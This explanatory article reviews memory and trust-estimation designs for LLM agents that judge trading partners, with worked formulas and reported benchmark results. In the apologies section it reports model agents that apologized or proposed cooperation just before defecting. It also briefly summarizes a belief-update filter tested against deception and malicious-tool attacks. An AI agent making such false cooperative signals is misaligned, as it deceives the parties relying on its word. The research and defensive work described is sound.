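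Raw records did not always work better than written lessons. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated phone and web apps, Qwen3.5-27B completed 66% of tasks without a memory, 73% with all the raw records in its prompt, and 76% with lessons written by ACE, a method with access to the correct answers. GPT-5 mini completed 14% without a memory, 23% with the records, and 10% with the lessons.

The main drawback of keeping raw histories is the space they take up. Zhang and colleagues expect that agents will eventually need summaries, because raw histories grow without limit and are hard to apply to new situations.

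Two recent designs keep the original records alongside the agent's notes or summaries. *Multimodal Filesystem Memory for Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that stores every episode unaltered in a file system and writes notes that cite the episodes they are based on. When a note seems doubtful or conflicts with a new observation, the agent can open the original. With GPT-6 Astra, this design reached 16 of 24 milestones in a long Minecraft task, compared with an average of 12.7 for the best alternative. *Use and Disuse* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that replaces old messages with increasingly abstract summaries but keeps the originals, which the agent can recover one level at a time. This system led or tied on seven of eight measures of memory and learning. Both designs have many other features, so these results do not show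 how much keeping the originals contributed.

The original records help only if the agent opens them. In Zeng and colleagues' system, the agent looks for more detail when it decides that missing information could affect its next step. "Ben is untrustworthy" seems complete, so Ada may not notice that anything is missing. It would be safer for the program to add the original records automatically whenever a judgment about a partner enters the prompt, though this takes up some of the space the summary was meant to save.

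### Expiry dates and contradiction checks

An expiry date would make a judgment lapse unless new evidence renewed it. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* describes MemoryBank, a system in which neglected memories fade while important ones that the agent often uses grow stronger. Under such a system, as with Smallville's recency score, Ada could renew her grudge against Ben just by reading it each time they trade. An expiry date would work better if it ran from the last event that supported the judgment. Ben last broke an agreement in the second round, so a judgment with an eight-round limit would lapse after the tenth, however often Ada had read it.

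Deleting the judgment at that point would be risky if Ben were still cheating. The program could instead start a new reflection that included all his trades since the judgment. That would take some extra model calls, but a justified warning would remain after the review.

A contradiction check compares a judgment with the agent's other memories and flags conflicts. Vague judgments are hard to check this way. For example, eight deliveries in a row do not strictly contradict "Ben is untrustworthy", because an untrustworthy partner may still deliver now and then. "Ben keeps fewer than half of his agreements" is easier to test. If it were true and his trades were independent, the chance of eight deliveries in a row would be less than 1 in 256.

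The survey describes confidence scores, contradiction checks and periodic expiry as necessary but underdeveloped. Of the four memory benchmarks it compares, only MemoryAgentBench tests whether agents can selectively forget, and most systems clearly fail that part. Expiry dates and contradiction checks for written judgments about partners remain proposals, but researchers have tested two related methods: numerical records that fade with time, and a step in which the agent compares what it expected with what it observed.

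### Estimates that depend on circumstances

Instead of a verdict, Ada could store an estimate of how likely Ben is to deliver under particular conditions. Qiao (2026), in *CADMAS-CTX*, describes such a system for agents that must decide whether to do a task themselves or hand it to a colleague. For each colleague, skill and type of situation, an agent keeps two numbers. The first, α, grows by 1 with every success, and the second, β, grows by 1 with every failure. The program then computes

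estimate = α / (α + β)

uncertainty = √[αβ / ((α + β)²(α + β + 1))]

score = estimate − 0.5 × uncertainty

An agent delegates only if a colleague's score exceeds its own by more than 0.05. Each type of situation is a combination of the task's difficulty, whether its steps depend on each other, and whether it requires tools.

Suppose Ada keeps separate numbers for shortages and for ordinary weeks, and that α and β both start at 1, as in the rule of succession:

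| Trades with Ben that Ada counts | α | β | Estimate | Uncertainty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortage: two broken | 1 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Ordinary weeks: none yet | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Ordinary weeks: eight kept | 9 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.85 |
| All ten trades together | 9 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.69 |

When the shortage ends, Ada's estimate goes back to 0.50 at once, because she has no evidence about how Ben behaves in an ordinary week. She keeps the low estimate for shortages and uses it again if another one begins.

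In Qiao's tests, a team of GPT-4o agents using this method answered 44.2% of the questions correctly on GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants. The same team scored 38.1% with a single estimate per skill and 35.4% with the default method of AutoGen, a widely used framework for agent teams. On a set of software bugs, the share fixed rose from 22.3% with single estimates to 31.4%. The tests measured delegation among cooperating agents that had no incentive to cheat. The method also requires a developer to choose the types of situation in advance. If the developer had not included shortages, Ben's two failures would count against him in ordinary weeks too.

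Subtracting uncertainty can also bring back the problem of avoidance. Suppose another seller has kept five of ten agreements, which gives an estimate of 0.50, an uncertainty of 0.14 and a score of 0.43. Before Ben has made any deliveries, his score for ordinary weeks is 0.36, so Ada would choose the other seller and learn nothing about Ben. The selection program that Chu and colleagues used adds a bonus for uncertainty instead. With the same weight of 0.5, Ben would score 0.64 and the other seller 0.57, so Ada would try Ben. The more a failed trade costs, the more sense it makes to use the penalty rather than the bonus.

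Feng, Yang and Poria (2026), in *Σ-Mem*, let old evidence fade. Their program keeps a matrix M for each agent and updates it after every task:

new M = γM + ηcφφᵀ

Here c is +1 if the agent was right and −1 if it was wrong, φ is a list of numbers that represents the type of task, γ (less than 1) shrinks the old evidence, and η is the weight of the new result. The program can then rate an agent for a new task by computing φᵀMφ, in which past results count for more if the tasks were similar. If all tasks are of one type, the rule becomes

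new score = γ × old score + ηc

With the illustrative values γ = 0.9 and η = 1, Ben's two failures give a score of −1.9, and two deliveries raise it to +0.36. Even after 20 failures in a row, six deliveries would make the score positive, whereas a simple count of successes minus failures would need 21. A long record of good conduct would fade just as quickly.

The tests of the method used five models from the Qwen family, each choosing among answers from several other agents. In one test where the reliable agent changed, Qwen3-0.6B's result rose from 46.2% to 71.1%. The memory needs an outside source to mark answers as right or wrong, and results on unfamiliar tasks improved as the share of marked answers grew. Ada can see whether a delivery arrived, but she might have no such check on a partner's advice. A score near zero is also ambiguous because it can mean either a mixed record or no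 record. α and β would distinguish the two.

Estimates can also be competing explanations. In *Hypothetical Minds* (2024), an agent writes guesses about what others are doing and scores them by how well they predict behavior. Ada's model might write "Ben breaks his agreements" and "Ben breaks his agreements only during shortages". The first guess would predict two of his ten moves correctly, and the second would predict all ten. A developer does not have to list the relevant circumstances in advance, but one of the model's guesses still has to mention shortages.

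Storing the right conditions helps little if the program retrieves the record in the wrong situation. *COUNTERMEM* (2026) describes agents that store tested corrections of past mistakes with the situations they apply to. Matching corrections to the current situation raised the two reported scores by 18.5 and 8.2 percentage points compared with no retrieval. Randomly chosen corrections raised them by only 0.6 and 0.4 points, and corrections reassigned to the wrong situations lowered them by about 1 point. Every correction had worked where it was first tested, so the harm came from using it elsewhere. Ada's record of the shortage could do similar harm if her program retrieved it in an ordinary week without its conditions.

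### Comparing expectations with events

Even an agent with good records may see contrary evidence and not change its behavior. Wang and colleagues found this in household tasks and developed a remedy called Estimate-Verify-Update. The agent keeps a written description of what it believes. After each action, it writes down the result it expects, compares this with what it observes, and revises the description before it acts again. If Ada expected Ben to withhold the grain but it arrived, she would have to write that the delivery contradicted her expectation.

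The researchers added the method to nine combinations of model and technique, and success rates rose for every combination on all six sets of tasks. With DeepSeek V3.2, which received only new instructions, success rates rose by 0.7 to 8.0 points. These gains were smallest, at most 3.1 points, when the agent already reasoned in writing before acting. Two small models that the researchers trained to use the method gained 1.5 to 31.6 points.

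The gains may not carry over to judgments of partners, because one delivery from Ben is much weaker evidence of his reliability than seeing a knife on a countertop is of where the knife is. Ada would have to adjust her estimate of Ben's reliability by an appropriate amount after each mismatch, since reversing her judgment every time would make her fickle.

In the method's formula, the model also has the new observation before it writes what it expected, so it could adjust the expectation to fit. Ada's program could avoid this by saving her prediction before Ben moves. The agent must also write several extra passages at every step. It relies on the latest description instead of the full history, so a detail such as the shortage is lost if one revision leaves it out.

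*Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that every change of belief should leave a record people can inspect. For each belief, the design stores its strength, its uncertainty, the evidence for it, the reliability of the source, and how vulnerable it is to manipulation. A language model proposes each change, and a filter limits or rejects large changes that are poorly supported. When several agents agree, the filter also checks whether their information is independent. In Ada's case, it might stop three copies of one rumor about Ben from counting as three pieces of evidence.

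The evidence for the design is preliminary. Li and colleagues simulated two kinds of manipulation, but they chose the random processes themselves, so the simulations mainly show that the filter works if their assumptions hold. They also tested a prototype. In 1,013 cases of deception involving text and images, the share of unsafe outcomes fell from 67.9% without the filter to 8.2% with it, and the filter wrongly blocked 1% of harmless cases. In 400 attacks on agents that use tools, the agents chose the attacker's tool 6.5% of the time without the filter and never with it. None of these tests measured cooperation.

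The filter mainly protects against changing a belief too easily, which is a different problem from a grudge. It might have stopped Ada's model from writing a sweeping judgment after two trades. But if the judgment was already in place, the filter could reject each of Ben's deliveries as too little evidence for a change, even though eight together are strong evidence. To avoid this, it would have to add up the evidence from the changes it rejected.

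### Apologies and compensation

Ben could also try to repair the relationship himself. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) examined what language models do after one agent has cheated another. They told two agents running on the same model that the agents were playing a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and gave them the outcome of the latest round. Each agent decided whether to apologize, saw the other's decision and message, and then chose whether to cooperate. In a second experiment, an agent that apologized could also take over some of the other's penalty points. Each case ended after the agents chose once whether to cooperate, so the study does not show whether cooperation lasted.

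The table covers cases in which one agent had defected while the other cooperated. The first two columns of figures come from the experiment without compensation, and the last two from the experiment that allowed it.

| Model | Offender cooperates after apologizing | Wronged agent then cooperates | Offender pays compensation | Wronged agent cooperates after compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% | 14 of 30 | 43% |
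| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% | 29 of 30 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% | 8 of 30 | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% | 30 of 30 | 3% |

An apology from GPT-5.5 or Gemini was a good sign that the offender would cooperate, but Mistral cooperated only about half the time after apologizing. Mistral also apologized when the other agent had cheated it. In all 30 such cases without an earlier history, both agents apologized and then both defected. Some messages proposed cooperation just before the sender defected.

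The figures do not show that apologies or payments caused any change in cooperation, because the agents chose whether to make them. Claude agents cooperated more when the offender apologized. Without an apology, offenders cooperated 41% of the time and their partners 46%. GPT-5.5 and Gemini almost always apologized after cheating, so they provide too few cases without an apology for comparison. Compensation was not reliably followed by more cooperation. With Claude, both agents cooperated in 21% of the cases with compensation and 56% of those with an apology alone. Both agents in each pair ran on the same model, so the results also do not show how a Claude agent would respond to an apology from a Mistral agent.

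If Ben apologizes, Ada has little reason to change her estimate until she knows how well apologies from agents like him predict deliveries. But the apology could be a good reason to give him a chance to show he has changed.

### The cost of giving Ben another chance

An agent that never again trusts a partner who cheated can't be cheated by that partner again. An agent that gives up this protection may lose points to an exploiter. The payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma make it possible to compare that loss with what the agent might gain by trusting again.

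Suppose Ada and Ben are both defecting and earn 1 point a round. Ada tests him by cooperating for two rounds. Both players choose at the same time, so in the first round Ben still defects, and Ada gets 0. If he has reformed, he answers her cooperation in the next round and keeps cooperating. Ada then earns 3 points instead of 1 in each of the ten rounds that follow the first, so her total gain is 10 × 2 − 1 = 19 points. If he has not reformed, she gets 0 in both test rounds, goes back to defecting and has lost 2 points. With p as the chance that Ben has reformed, the test pays if

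19p − 2(1 − p) > 0, or p > 2/21

This is about 9.5%, so Ada should run the test even if she thinks it is quite likely to fail. One round would not be enough, because she would have to stop before Ben could respond.

The threshold is low because the assumptions favor the test. Changing one at a time gives the following results:

| Assumption | Chance of reform at which the test breaks even |
|---|---|
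| As above | 9.5% |
| Ben answers only after two cooperative rounds, and Ada tests for three | 15.8% |
| Only three rounds follow the first | 28.6% |
| Ada could earn 2 points a round with someone else | 33.3% |
| Each betrayal costs Ada 10 points instead of 1 | 66.7% |

If Ada could earn 3 points a round with another partner, the test could never be worthwhile, because a reformed Ben would offer no more than that. It also could not be worthwhile if she lost 20 points or more with each betrayal. Permanent distrust is reasonable in such cases, for instance if a single broken agreement could ruin her.

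The calculation also assumes that Ben responds to what Ada does. If he delivered every time no matter what she did, cooperating would lower her score from 5 points a round to 3. A test would still show her that he is reliable, but she would need some reason other than her own points to cooperate.

If Ben has not reformed, he gains from being tested, because he earns 5 points instead of 1 in each of the two rounds. He therefore has a reason to apologize again and ask for another test. If Ada agreed to a test every ten rounds, she would lose 2 of the 10 points she would otherwise earn in that time. She could limit the loss by requiring new evidence, such as the end of the shortage or deliveries to other buyers, before each further test. It would also help if Ben transferred 2 points to her before the test. She would then lose nothing if he failed, though he could still gain 6 points overall.

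If Ben is a patient exploiter, he might cooperate throughout a test with small orders and then cheat on the first large one. Ada can reduce this risk by raising the stakes gradually and keeping separate estimates of his reliability for small and large trades. That way, she doesn't treat twenty deliveries of a single sack as proof that he would deliver a thousand.
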